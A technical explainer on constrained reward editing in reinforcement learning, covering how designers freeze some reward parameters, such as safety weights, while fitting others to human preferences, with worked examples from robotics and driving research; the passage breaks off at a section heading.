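# Constrained reward editing: changing some parameters of a reward function while holding the rest fixed

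## Reward functions, their parameters and learning from preferences

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error, a reward function gives the agent's behaviour a numerical score, and training or planning steers the agent towards the highest total. The function has adjustable parameters, such as how much speed is worth or how heavily a collision counts. Constrained reward editing changes some of these parameters, usually to fit a person's preferences, while holding the others at their present values. The aim is to keep the behaviour that the fixed parameters were meant to secure, such as a robot staying clear of people.

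"Constrained reward editing" is a descriptive label, and researchers do versions of it under other names. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) uses the name one-at-a-time learning for a method in which a robot arm changes a single parameter of its reward function each time a person pushes it. Reward repair, as in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), adds a learned correction to an existing reward function without changing the function itself. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) does much the same. *FLoRA* (2025) uses the term style adaptation for adapting a robot's reward function to a user's preferences without changing its original parameters. *PROMO* (Mousa, Rachman and colleagues, 2026) uses "objective/prior factorization" for a four-legged robot whose operator can set the priority of three goals but cannot change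 the terms that keep its gait viable.

### Features, weights and the linear reward

A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions. Following a policy produces a trajectory, the sequence of situations and actions from start to finish. The return is the total reward over a trajectory. A feature is a measured quantity of behaviour, such as distance covered. A weight is a number that multiplies a feature, and their product is one reward term. A reward parameter is any adjustable number in the reward function, such as a weight, a threshold or a parameter of a neural network.

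In the simplest arrangement the return is the sum of the weighted features:

R = w·f = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

For example, a robot that delivers medicines in a hospital might have a reward function with three features (progress, smoothness and contact risk) and two routes to choose from.

| | Progress | Smoothness | Contact risk | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1 | 1 | −1 | |
| Route A | 10 | 2 | 3 | 10 + 2 − 3 = 9 |
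| Route B | 6 | 5 | 0 | 6 + 5 − 0 = 11 |

Route B has the higher return, so the robot takes it. In *CRED*, Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026) study a similar robot that crosses a road network, with path length and type of ground as its features. They sum each feature over the steps of a trajectory, with a discount that makes later steps count for less. The figures in the table are sums of this kind, without the discount.

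The weights work as exchange rates. At (1, 1, −1), one more unit of contact risk cancels one unit of progress. Only the ratios between the weights affect the choice of route. Doubling all three weights gives returns of 18 and 22, and B still has the higher return. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) therefore treats a set of weights as a direction and ignores its length.

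Linear rewards are common in robotics. In *Learning to Walk With Less* (2025), the reward for a walking robot is a weighted sum in which some terms reward following the commanded velocity and others penalize bouncing, excessive torque and abrupt changes of action. The driving reward in *Drive My Way* (2026) is a weighted sum of safety, efficiency and comfort. One reason for using linear rewards is that people can read them and see how each term is traded off against the others. Shi and Knox also cite Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's argument, from a 2000 paper on inferring rewards from behaviour, that linear rewards are necessary to keep the computation feasible and are generally sufficient, because a designer can build any nonlinearity into the features.

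If contact risk is a plain linear feature, the tenth brush against a trolley is penalised as much as the first, and contact beside a patient's bed as much as contact in an empty corridor. A designer who wants to treat these cases differently has to build the difference into the definition of contact risk, which then has parameters of its own. In *Drive My Way*, for example, the safety term adds reward only when the time to collision (roughly, how long until two vehicles would hit each other if nothing changed) is above a threshold. A change in the driver's requested style can shift that threshold, the desired speed and the comfort limits, as well as the three weights. Changing the threshold changes what counts as safe, even if the weight on safety stays fixed.

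A missing feature is worse than a crude one because no choice of weights can express a preference about it. In an example from *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), a person pushes a robot arm to keep a cup upright. The arm's reward features explain this push poorly, and the learning algorithm changes the weight on distance to the table.

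Some reward functions have no readable weights. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained neural networks as reward functions for Atari games and simulated robots, without hand-made features for the games. Nobody can identify the parameter for smoothness in such a network, which is one reason some of the methods above hold a whole reward function fixed and learn an addition to it.

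### From comparisons to weights

Most people could watch two deliveries and say which they liked better, though few could say how many units of progress a unit of smoothness is worth to them. Choosing the better of two deliveries expresses a preference. Christiano and colleagues found that in some domains people gave comparisons more easily than numerical scores, and that the comparisons were just as useful.

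The standard bridge from comparisons to numbers is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It makes the probability that a person prefers A to B depend only on the difference between the two returns:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(R(A) − R(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The logistic function, σ, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal returns give a probability of 50%, a lead of 2 gives 88%, and a lead of 4 gives 98%. With the delivery robot's present weights, route A has a return 2 lower, so the model predicts a 12% chance that a person prefers A. Christiano and colleagues compare this model to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.

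Fitting uses the known comparisons to find the weights that make people's actual choices as probable as possible under the model. The usual measure of misfit is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each actual choice, summed over all the comparisons. For one person who prefers route A, the misfit at the present weights is −ln(0.12), or about 2.1. With a progress weight of 2 instead of 1, route A would lead by 2 and the misfit would drop to about 0.13. An optimiser reduces the misfit by changing the weights in many small steps.

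With a linear reward, the calculation needs only the difference between the two feature lists. For A minus B that is (4, −3, 3): route A has four more units of progress, three fewer of smoothness and three more of contact risk. A preference for A then amounts to the condition

4w₁ − 3w₂ + 3w₃ > 0

and the present weights fail it, since 4 − 3 − 3 = −2. Shi and Knox build their whole method on conditions like this. Each answer rules out half of the possible directions for the weights, and well-chosen questions narrow the remainder quickly. Their procedure treats every answer as correct. Tung and colleagues allow for noise: they keep a probability distribution over possible weights and use the Bradley–Terry formula to revise it after each answer, so that a surprising answer shifts the distribution without ruling anything out.

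Allowing for noise matters with real people. Christiano and colleagues showed contractors pairs of clips one to two seconds long. They counted a tie as half a vote for each clip and dropped pairs that the contractor could not compare. They also assumed that one answer in ten was random, because people make slips even when one clip is plainly better. Applied to the delivery robot, that assumption would raise the 12% to about 16%. It would also keep the model's probability for any answer from falling below 5%, which limits the penalty for disagreeing with a single odd judgement.

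Doubling all the weights does not change the choice of route, but it doubles the gap between the returns, which lowers the predicted chance that a person prefers A from 12% to about 2%. The direction of the weight vector therefore represents what people want, and its length how consistently they choose. Tung and colleagues cap the length at 1 so that the answer is unique.

Weights fitted to a person's preferences may not describe what that person values. *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* (2026) illustrates this with simulated passengers, whose true preferences were known. Their emotions depended on speed and the size of the acceleration, whereas the car's controller scored a squared shortfall in speed, a squared acceleration and a nonlinear motion-sickness cost. After 32 rounds of preferences the weights had settled, and the weight on speed for a passenger named Alice lay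 between 0.865 and 0.983. These weights describe how much each of the controller's features helps to explain the comparisons, not the coefficients that determined the simulated passenger's emotions. With human passengers, there would be no way to inspect the true coefficients.

Lambert's *The Nature of Preferences*, a chapter of the RLHF Book, a textbook on learning from human feedback, points out that people's preferences drift, even during a long labelling session, and that a reward model at best compresses many dimensions into one number. The book's *Lecture 8*, on preference data, adds that preferences over complicated things can be circular. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of reward weights can match all three preferences.

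### Reward, policy and behaviour

A person's comment changes how a robot acts in three separate steps. First, a person or an algorithm edits the reward function. Then a planner or a training run produces a policy suited to the edited function. Finally, the robot acts, and people can observe what it does. Referring to all three steps as "changing the robot's behaviour" causes much confusion about what an edit preserves.

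Suppose the hospital raises the delivery robot's weight on progress from 1 to 1.4. Route A now scores 13 and route B scores 13.4, so the robot still takes route B when the planner runs again. At 1.6 the scores are 15 and 14.6, and the robot switches to A. The switch comes at 1.5, so an observer in the corridor would see no sign of an edit that kept the weight below that value.

The work needed to turn a reward edit into new behaviour depends on the kind of robot. The arm that Losey and colleagues used plans its path explicitly, so after each push it can update its reward weights and compute a new path during the same task. They see an advantage in updating the reward instead of only changing the path where the person pushed, because an arm that learns to pass closer to one table will also pass closer to the next one. A policy trained by reinforcement learning is harder to change. Mousa and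 colleagues note that the trade-off between objectives is fixed once training ends, and that changing it usually takes a new reward design, another round of training or a switch to another controller. They avoided this delay by training one policy in advance on many settings of their robot's three priorities, so the operator's chosen setting is an input to the finished policy. Behaviour still follows the setting imperfectly. Across 100 settings in simulation, the mean correlation between the priority on an objective and the result on that objective was 0.843.

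Christiano and colleagues describe their approach as separating learning a goal from learning the behaviour that achieves it. Policy training, the collection of comparisons and the fitting of the reward run in parallel, each at its own pace. The reward function therefore keeps changing while the policy trains on it, so they chose training algorithms that can handle such changes. The clips that people judge come from the current policy, so an edit to the reward eventually changes the evidence for later edits.

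The same path can also have different features in a different environment, as Tung and colleagues stress. Route A might carry three units of contact risk at noon and none at night, even with the same reward function and policy.

### One comment and three weights

A member of the hospital's staff watches both deliveries and tells the robot's operator that they prefer route A because it is faster. The Bradley–Terry model can use the preference but not the reason, because the record of a comparison contains only the two trajectories and the choice.

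Without the reason, the preference is compatible with very different edits. Changing one weight at a time, the operator could satisfy it in any of these ways:

- raise the weight on progress above 1.5;
- lower the weight on smoothness below 1/3;
- weaken the contact penalty, so that its weight lies above −1/3.

All of these changes make the robot take route A, and a fitting procedure that is free to change everything will generally mix them. But they lead to different choices if the next delivery offers a quick route with features (9, 4, 5) and a slow one with features (6, 4, 0). If the operator has raised the progress weight to 1.6, the slow route wins by 13.6 to 13.4 and the robot avoids the contact. If the operator has instead moved the contact weight to −0.3, the quick route wins by 11.5 to 10, and the robot accepts five units of contact risk because of a remark about speed.

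Losey and colleagues call this unintended learning, meaning a change to a part of the reward that the person's feedback was not about. The staff member said nothing about contact or smoothness. So before fitting begins, somebody has to decide which of the three weights the comment may change and mark the others as fixed.

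## Dividing the parameters into tunable and frozen

A tunable parameter is one that an update may change, and a frozen parameter keeps its present value. To write the division down exactly, list all the reward parameters in one vector, θ, and sort them into two parts:

θ = (θ_tunable, θ_frozen)

An equivalent form shows which rewards the update can reach:

θ = θ₀ + S·u

Here θ₀ is the vector of current parameter values, and u lists the changes to the tunable parameters. The selection matrix S assigns each change to the right parameter. It has one row for every parameter and one column for every tunable parameter, and each column has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. A mask, a list with a 1 for each tunable parameter and a 0 for each frozen one, contains the same information.

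The delivery robot has θ₀ = (1, 1, −1) for progress, smoothness and contact risk. The staff member's comment was about speed, so the operator chooses the mask (1, 0, 0). Then u is a single number, and

θ = (1, 1, −1) + (1, 0, 0)·u = (1 + u, 1, −1)

As u varies, these vectors trace a straight line through the three-dimensional space of weights. If the operator also makes smoothness tunable, the line becomes a plane. In general, making k of the n parameters tunable gives a flat, k-dimensional slice of the parameter space that contains the current reward. The result stays within this slice no matter how much data is added, though more data can change its position there.

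On the robot's line, the condition for preferring route A, 4w₁ − 3w₂ + 3w₃ > 0, becomes 4(1 + u) − 6 > 0, or u > 0.5, which gives the same threshold of 1.5 for the progress weight as before. The edits that lowered the weight on smoothness or weakened the contact penalty lie off the line, so the fitting procedure cannot produce them. A route's new return is its old return plus u times its progress, so if two routes have equal progress, changing u does not change the gap between their returns.

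### Weights, thresholds and whole groups of terms

Yin, Ramzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pictura*, train simulated cars with a reward of eleven terms, which contain several kinds of number that a designer might freeze. The reward for a collision is −(α + 0.1|v|), where α is an adjustable weight and v is the car's speed in metres per second. The 0.1 is a fixed shape constant that makes the penalty larger for faster crashes. When α is zero, the bottom of its range, a crash at 10 m/s still gives a reward of −1.

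The comfort term penalises the car for exceeding fixed thresholds, such as an acceleration of 3 m/s², and the weight of that penalty varies. In the goal term, the reward for reaching a goal is fixed at 1, but the distance at which the car counts as having arrived varies from 2 to 12 metres.

Freezing a term's weight therefore does not freeze the term. In *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving*, the collision-risk cost depends on the time to collision, TTC:

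cost = [1 − min(TTC / 5, 1)]²

With the 5-second threshold, a time to collision (TTC) of 2.5 seconds incurs a penalty of 0.25. Lowering the threshold to 2.5 seconds would remove that penalty even if the weight stayed the same. The researchers keep both the threshold and the weight fixed, whereas *Drive My Way* makes its safety weight and threshold tunable.

A designer can also freeze a group of terms, including every weight, threshold and constant in them. Reward repair is the extreme case, in which the designer freezes the whole existing function.

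### Grounds for choosing a division

Designers of driving systems often freeze safety terms and tune style terms. *Distill to Think, Foresee to Act* (2026), for instance, uses the same weights for avoiding collisions and staying on the drivable area in every driving style. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) instead tunes the collision weight. With preferences for aggressive driving, two fitting methods both lowered it from a default of 0.5 to nearly zero. With preferences for cautious driving, one of them raised it to 2.4. The near-zero weight may fit the aggressive preferences well, but a designer who freezes the collision weight is deciding that a preference for fast driving should not determine how much a crash matters, even where the data support a lower value.

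Another division separates what any user would want from what a particular user wants. *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (Vats, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studies a robot that picks objects off a conveyor and packs them. One part of its reward, the same for every user, subtracts a fixed amount if the robot collides with something or drops an object. The other part covers the user's preferences, such as which shelf a plate belongs on or whether the robot may put its fingers inside a mug. The robot doesn't know these preferences at first and learns them by asking the user.

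A designer may also freeze a parameter because they trust its current value. Suppose the hospital's engineers set the contact penalty after months of trials but guessed the smoothness weight. One comment from a staff member is about as reliable as their guess, but it is weak evidence against the trial results. If the engineers had guessed the contact penalty too, this reason for freezing it would disappear, though the safety reason would remain.

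Some parameters are hard to learn because the relevant events almost never appear in the data. *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Wu and Lv, 2020) infers drivers' reward weights from recordings of highway traffic. For each driver, it fits the weights to 35 five-second stretches of driving by comparing what the driver did with simulated alternatives. The collision weight is fixed at −10 because fixing it modelled drivers more accurately than learning it.

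The likely reason is their update rule. For each feature, it adjusts the weight based on the difference between the human total and the model's expected total, then pulls the weight slightly towards zero to prevent overfitting. A driver who never crashes has a collision total of zero. If some of the simulated alternatives crash, the rule makes the collision weight more negative. If none do, only the pull remains, and the weight shrinks towards zero. The learned weight would therefore depend largely on which alternatives the simulator generated, and hardly at all on how much the driver minds crashing.

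Huang and colleagues fixed the collision weight for all drivers and personalised the other weights. They measured the distance between a driver's actual position after five seconds and the closest of the model's three most likely predictions. Across 100 drivers, this distance averaged 2.07 metres with individual weights and 2.68 metres with one shared set.

These grounds can conflict. Smoothness is a matter of taste for most deliveries, but it also affects safety when a robot carries open containers. The operator could then split the smoothness term in two and freeze only the part that covers spills.

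### Personalised driving with a fixed core

Surmann, de Heuvel and Bennewitz (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving*, build the division into the reward from the start. At each time step their simulated car receives five rewards:

(r_core, r_aggressiveness, r_comfort, r_speed, r_efficiency)

The core reward, which the user cannot change, covers collisions, off-road driving, lane keeping, progress along the route and general driving performance. The other four rewards describe driving styles, and the user sets a weight between 0 and 1 for each. During training these weights sum to one, so only three of them can vary independently.

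Far more parameters are frozen than tunable. The core contains 19 constants, including base penalties of 5 for a collision and 1.2 for driving off the road, and a bonus of 20 for reaching the final goal. The style terms contain another ten. Comfort, for example, has separate penalties for abrupt steering, changes of speed and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). A user can ask for more comfort but cannot change these penalties, so someone who minds sharp steering but not hard braking cannot express that preference.

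The researchers trained one policy on randomly sampled style weights and gave it those weights as input, so the user can change the style without retraining. They then varied each style weight in six steps, with 20 episodes at each step. Raising the weight on speed made the car significantly faster, and raising the weight on comfort significantly reduced jerk. At one junction, the car's lateral acceleration peaked at 4.2 m/s² with the weight entirely on aggressiveness and at 0.9 m/s² with the weight entirely on comfort.

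Surmann and colleagues write that the core elements ensure safe driving whatever the user's preferences. Their results do not test this directly, because they average collision rates over 540 preference settings, which does not show whether aggressive settings led to more collisions than comfortable ones. Performance was also modest, with the car completing 57% of the route on average.

### Policies that take reward parameters as an input

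Yin and colleagues apply the same idea to a much larger share of the reward. At the start of each episode, every simulated car draws new values for twelve reward parameters and receives them as part of its observation. The collision weight, for example, can be anywhere between 0 and 3. The policy learns to drive under each combination. The only fixed coefficients are a small reward for moving forward along the lane and a very small penalty for time spent moving.

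Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, use a similar reward, with ten sampled parameters and the same two fixed ones. After training, they turn one policy into three kinds of driver by choosing different inputs. Some of the settings are:

| Reward parameter | Aggressive | Normal | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed below which reaching the goal counts (m/s) | 30 | 20 | 5 |
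| Collision weight | 0.2 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Weight on leaving the road | 0.2 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Discomfort weight | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Forward motion (frozen) | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Time spent moving (frozen) | 0.000025 | 0.000025 | 0.000025 |

Distelzweig and colleagues make safety tunable and freeze a minor reward for forward motion. This reverses the usual arrangement and would be strange for a car with passengers. They chose it because they want varied traffic in which to test other driving systems, since a system can look robust when it has only adapted to one predictable kind of driver.

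The collision term again has the form −(α + 0.1|v|). The aggressive driver's collision weight α is one fifteenth of the normal driver's. At 10 m/s, however, the collision penalty is 1.2 for the aggressive driver and 4.0 for the normal driver, a ratio of about one to three, because the frozen part, 0.1|v|, adds 1.0 to both.

A policy of this kind has trained with many values of each tunable parameter but only one value of each frozen parameter, so an operator can change a tunable parameter immediately, within the range used in training, but needs another training run to change a frozen one. Making reward parameters tunable in this way can add little to the network's size or training time. Distelzweig and colleagues' network grew from 614,000 to 635,000 parameters when they added the reward inputs, and training either version took about 20 hours on eight graphics processors.

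### Penalties, bounds and frozen policies

A penalty on changing a parameter discourages movement but, unlike a hard freeze, does not prevent it. Suppose the operator lets the delivery robot's contact weight, c, move while the other two weights stay at 1, and adds 10(c + 1)² to the misfit to discourage movement away from −1. A single preference for route A moves the weight to −0.87. Ten identical preferences move it to −0.29, and the robot switches to route A despite the extra contact. Enough data will overcome the penalty, because each comparison adds to the misfit while the penalty formula stays the same. The penalty that Huang and colleagues use is even less like a freeze, because it pulls the learned weights towards zero instead of towards their present values.

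A bound lets a parameter vary freely within a range. *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (2021) gives a reason to use one. The researchers tried to infer reward weights from 5,581 recorded lane changes, but the procedure failed to converge for 2,302 of them. They found that it could fail when the algorithm gave a positive weight to departures from the driver's desired speed, which rewards the driver for missing that speed. They suggest that forcing this weight to stay negative might have prevented the failures. Such a bound would keep a penalty from becoming a reward, but it would still allow a contact weight of −1 to shrink to −0.001.

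Researchers also speak of freezing a policy or part of its network, which doesn't determine which reward parameters are frozen. *CARE-Drive* (2026) froze two parts of a driving system and trained another part for five more epochs with different values of one reward coefficient. Raising the coefficient from 0 to 1 improved the driving score from 88.738 to 88.840, and at 2 the score fell slightly below the original. Surmann and colleagues froze the image-processing part of their network for the first 7,200 of a million training steps. A policy can also change completely during training while every reward parameter stays frozen.

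### Weights that must sum to one

Some systems require the weights to sum to one, so changing one weight means changing at least one other. Suppose the absolute values of the delivery robot's weights for progress, smoothness and contact risk must sum to one, and the weights start at (1/3, 1/3, −1/3). Raising the progress weight to 1/2 leaves 1/2 for smoothness and contact risk together. If they share it equally, the weights become (1/2, 1/4, −1/4).

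Both weights that were supposed to stay frozen have changed, but the ratio between them is the same. The new weights point in the same direction as (2, 1, −1), so the robot chooses the same routes as if the operator had raised the original progress weight from 1 to 2 and left the other two alone. Preserving the ratios among the frozen weights is therefore enough for route choice. Taking the whole increase out of the contact weight would give (1/2, 1/3, −1/6), which halves the weight on contact risk relative to smoothness, so the two weights would not be frozen in any useful sense.

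The softmax function, a common way to produce positive weights that sum to one, preserves the ratios automatically. It gives each weight an underlying score, η, and computes

wᵢ = e^(ηᵢ) / (e^(η₁) + … + e^(ηₙ))

Changing η₁ alone multiplies all the other weights by the same factor, so freezing the other scores fixes the ratios among their weights but not the weights themselves.

*Preference-Adaptive Control* holds one weight at a fixed value by dividing the total in two stages. Collision risk always gets 0.5, and a softmax divides the other 0.5 among speed, motion sickness and acceleration according to the passenger's preferences. Speed starts with a third of the passenger's half, or about 0.17 overall. After the system learns from the simulated passenger Alice at medium susceptibility to motion sickness, speed has 98.3% of that half, or about 0.49. The collision weight is still 0.5, but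 it has gone from three times the speed weight to roughly equal to it. For Bob, another simulated passenger, at low susceptibility, the collision weight ends at more than seven times the speed weight.

Tuning some weights under an ordinary freeze also changes these exchange rates. The two-stage arrangement limits the change, because no passenger can raise the speed weight above 0.5. The delivery robot's original weights have no such limit, so the progress weight could rise to 50 while the contact weight stays at −1.

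### Terms rescaled by running statistics

A frozen weight can also lose its meaning when the training procedure rescales the term it multiplies. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used procedure, generates several attempts at the same task and scores each attempt relative to the group. With several reward terms, GRPO ordinarily adds them and then rescales the total. *CorrGRPO* (2026) points out that this changes the overall scale but preserves the relative weights of the terms.

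*GDPO* (Liu et al., 2026) rescales each reward term separately before adding them up, to keep finer distinctions between combinations of rewards. *Decomposer* (2026), which uses this method to train a system that converts symbolic music into programs, subtracts the group's mean from each term k, divides by the group's standard deviation σₖ (plus a tiny constant to avoid division by zero), and multiplies the result by the weight wₖ. This stops a term with large variations from dominating the others. It also makes the effective weight on one unit of the original term about wₖ/σₖ, which varies from group to group because σₖ does.

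Suppose the delivery robot trains this way with a frozen contact weight of −1. Early in training, its attempts vary widely and contact risk has a standard deviation of 2, so one unit of contact risk adds −0.5 to the reward. Later, the robot rarely touches anything and the standard deviation falls to 0.2, so one unit adds −5. If the standard deviation of progress has stayed at 2, the robot will now give up ten times as much progress to avoid one unit of contact risk, although nobody has edited the reward.

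Tuning another weight can have the same effect. A higher progress weight changes the routes the robot tries, which changes the spread of contact risk and so the effective contact weight. To keep the exchange rate between contact and progress steady, the operator would also have to freeze both standard deviations.

Huang and colleagues instead divide each feature by its maximum in the dataset, which keeps the scale fixed. Their collision weight of −10 therefore means the same thing throughout the fitting, though it could mean something different in a dataset with a different maximum.

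### Constants shared between terms

In Surmann and colleagues' driving reward, the speed term appears twice. It is one of the four styles that the user can weight, and it is also part of the frozen core whenever the road ahead is clear. The term is

r_speed = δ·(1 − |v_target − v| / v_target), with δ = 1.75

At half the target speed, it gives a reward of 0.875. Doubling δ to make the speed style more pronounced also doubles this reward in the core, which was supposed to stay fixed. Freezing the core therefore freezes δ in the style term too, leaving only the user's weight to adjust.

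The selection matrix S can represent the link between the two appearances of δ. If θ lists them separately, any column of S that changes one must also have a 1 in the row for the other, so no mask can mark one as tunable and the other as frozen. The designer can remove the link by giving the core and the style term separate copies of δ, both starting at 1.75.

Two parameters can also be linked because one multiplies the other. In Yin and colleagues' reward, the weight on lane alignment multiplies its whole term, including a second coefficient that sets the extra penalty for moving fast against the direction of the lane. The weight varies from 0.00025 to 0.025, so freezing only the second coefficient would still let the penalty vary by a factor of 100.

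Even a simulator setting can act as a shared constant. Yin and colleagues multiply five of their terms, including the two for lane keeping, by the length of a time step (0.1 seconds), but apply the comfort and overspeed penalties in full at every step. Halving the time step would leave the lane-keeping rewards per second unchanged, because twice as many steps would each count for half as much. A car that kept speeding, however, would incur the overspeed penalty twice as often, even though no coefficient in the reward function had changed.

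## Restricting the optimiser to the tunable parameters

The simplest way to enforce a mask is to give the optimiser only u, the list of changes to the tunable parameters, and rebuild the full vector as θ = θ₀ + S·u whenever it is needed to evaluate the reward function. No entry of u affects a frozen parameter, so the optimiser cannot change one. Much existing software works on the whole vector θ, in which case the operator has to add the restriction to the optimiser's update rule.

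### Masking the gradient

A gradient-based optimiser works out how quickly the misfit changes with each parameter, then moves all the parameters a short way in the direction that reduces it fastest. For a single preference under the Bradley–Terry model, one step is

w ← w + η·(1 − p)·d

Here d is the difference between the two feature lists, p is the probability that the model currently gives to the person's choice, and η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. A choice that the model considered unlikely produces a large step. To apply the mask m, multiply each entry of d by the matching entry of m:

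w ← w + η·(1 − p)·(m₁d₁, m₂d₂, m₃d₃)

The staff member preferred route A, so d = (4, −3, 3). At the weights (1, 1, −1), the model gives that choice a probability of 0.12. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first unmasked step adds 0.1 × 0.88 × (4, −3, 3), or about (0.35, −0.26, 0.26), to the weights. The mask (1, 0, 0) keeps only the first component, 0.35. Both versions below stop as soon as route A has the higher return.

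| | Unmasked weights | A's lead | Masked weights | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 1, −1) | −2 | (1, 1, −1) | −2 |
| Step 1 | (1.35, 0.74, −0.74) | 0.99 | (1.35, 1, −1) | −0.59 |
| Step 2 | stopped | | (1.61, 1, −1) | 0.44 |

The unmasked update finishes sooner because all three weights contribute. It also cuts the contact penalty by a quarter in response to a remark about speed. Both resulting reward functions rank route A first here, but they can rank routes differently at another junction.

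The table also shows that fitting all the weights freely and then restoring the frozen ones does not work. Restoring smoothness and contact after the unmasked step gives (1.35, 1, −1), and with those weights route B still scores 0.59 higher. The free fit raised the progress weight only part of the way because changes to the other two weights made up the rest of the difference. A masked fit has to find the progress weight that suits the frozen values.

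Without the stopping rule, neither version would converge. A bigger lead for route A always makes the single preference more probable, so the masked progress weight would keep rising, reaching about 3.3 after 1,000 steps. In practice, a small penalty on large changes or comparisons that favour slower routes would limit the increase.

### Weight decay and momentum

Setting a parameter's gradient to zero does not always freeze it. AdamW, a widely used optimiser, applies decoupled weight decay, which shrinks every parameter by a fixed proportion at each step, separately from the gradient. With decay rate λ, each step multiplies the parameter by (1 − ηλ). At a learning rate of 0.01 and a decay of 0.05 the factor is 0.9995, and after 1,000 steps

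−1 × 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ −0.61

The contact penalty has shrunk by almost two-fifths, although its gradient was zero throughout. The frozen smoothness weight has shrunk in the same proportion, from 1 to 0.61. The progress weight at which the robot switches to route A therefore falls from 1.5 to 0.91. If the preference data kept the progress weight at 1, the robot would switch routes without any intended edit.

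An ordinary penalty on large weights is less dangerous because it is part of the misfit. It reaches the parameters through the gradient, so the mask removes it along with the rest of the gradient.

Momentum causes a similar fault when the operator applies the mask partway through a run. An optimiser with momentum repeats a fraction, often nine-tenths, of its previous movement at every step. Suppose the first step is unmasked and moves the contact weight from −1 to −0.74, and the operator then sets that weight's gradient to zero. The leftover movement adds up to nine times the first step. If the run continues long enough, the contact weight ends near 1.6, and the robot earns reward for touching things.

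Optimising u avoids both faults if the run starts with fresh momentum. Weight decay on u is also useful, since it pulls the tunable parameters towards their present values instead of towards zero. If the software can only optimise the whole vector, the operator can copy the frozen values back in after every step. The frozen entries should be exactly the same before and after training, which is easy to check.

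### Fixed values in a Bayesian update

Tung and colleagues use a Bayesian method, with a probability distribution over the weights. To freeze a parameter in such a method, the operator conditions on its value, considering only combinations of weights in which the parameter has that value. Bayesian software may instead average over the frozen parameter, which treats it as unknown and gives a different answer.

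Suppose the delivery robot's smoothness weight is 1, its progress weight is either 1 or 2, and its contact weight is either −1 or −0.2. All four combinations start out equally probable, and then the staff member prefers route A.

| Progress | Contact | A's lead | Probability of preferring A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −2 | 12% |
| 2 | −1 | 2 | 88% |
| 1 | −0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 2 | −0.2 | 4.4 | 99% |

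Bayes' rule makes the new probability of each combination proportional to the figure in the last column. Conditioning on a contact weight of −1 leaves only the first two rows and gives an 88% probability that the progress weight is 2. Averaging uses all four rows and gives a lower probability, 72%, because a weak contact penalty could also explain the choice. It also raises the probability of the weak penalty from 50% to 61%, so a planner that used the average of each weight would use a contact weight of −0.51.

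Averaging over the contact penalty is right for someone who does not know the penalty and wants an estimate of the progress weight that reflects that uncertainty. Conditioning on a frozen value suits an operator who has decided what the penalty will be, but the estimate is overconfident if that value differs from the person's own. If the staff member's own contact weight is −0.2, the last two rows apply, and the probability of a progress weight of 2 is only 62%.

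Zeng, Mu and Shao (2024), in *Learning Reward for Robot Skills Using Large Language Models via Self-Alignment*, applied a Bayesian update to reward functions with many kinds of parameter. A language model wrote a reward function for a task such as opening a cabinet, and later ranked the robot's attempts from text descriptions. To fit the parameters to the rankings, they used the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which moves at random through the possible values and visits probable ones more often. Every parameter had a minimum and a maximum, and setting the two equal would freeze that parameter.

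Zeng and colleagues used the limits to impose a weaker restriction. When the reward function agreed with the language model's rankings but the robot still failed at the task, the language model selected a parameter to raise or lower, and the search considered only values in that direction. The data for each update also included equal numbers of pairs on which the two rankings agreed and pairs on which they disagreed. This protects existing rankings but doesn't fix parameter values as a freeze does. For example, if none of the sampled attempts involved a collision, an update could preserve every ranking in the sample and still change the collision penalty.

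### Slicing the space of weights

If every answer is exact, as Shi and Knox assume, the condition 4w₁ − 3w₂ + 3w₃ > 0 restricts the weights to a half-space, which is everything on one side of a plane through the origin. The weights that satisfy every answer so far form a cone with its tip at the origin.

Freezing parameters leaves only a slice of this cone. With smoothness fixed at 1 and contact at −1, the slice is part of a line, and the preference for route A requires w₁ > 1.5. Suppose the staff member also prefers a slow route with features (6, 4, 0) to a quick one with features (9, 4, 5). This adds the condition −3w₁ − 5w₃ > 0, which gives w₁ < 5/3 when w₃ = −1. Together, the two answers confine the progress weight to the range between 1.5 and 1.67. If no value of w₁ had satisfied both answers, the slice would be empty. Without the freeze, the same two answers also permit weights such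 as (1, 0.1, −1), where the smoothness weight is close to zero.

Shi and Knox's method needs fewer questions when fewer weights are tunable. The number of questions grows roughly in proportion to the number of tunable weights multiplied by the logarithm of the precision required. With only one tunable weight, the method amounts to repeatedly halving the range of possible values, so ten well-chosen questions narrow a range of width 8 to less than 0.01.

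Freezing a single weight restricts the optimiser very little. Suppose the operator freezes the contact weight at −1 and leaves progress and smoothness free. Raising both to 2 leads to the same routes as keeping them at 1 and halving the contact penalty. In general, every direction with a negative contact weight crosses the plane w₃ = −1 exactly once, so the optimiser can still reach every trade-off between contact and the other two features. The freeze fixes the scale of the weights and the sign of the contact weight, but no exchange rate. To fix an exchange rate, the operator has to freeze two weights or put limits on the tunable ones.

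### The cost of trying candidates

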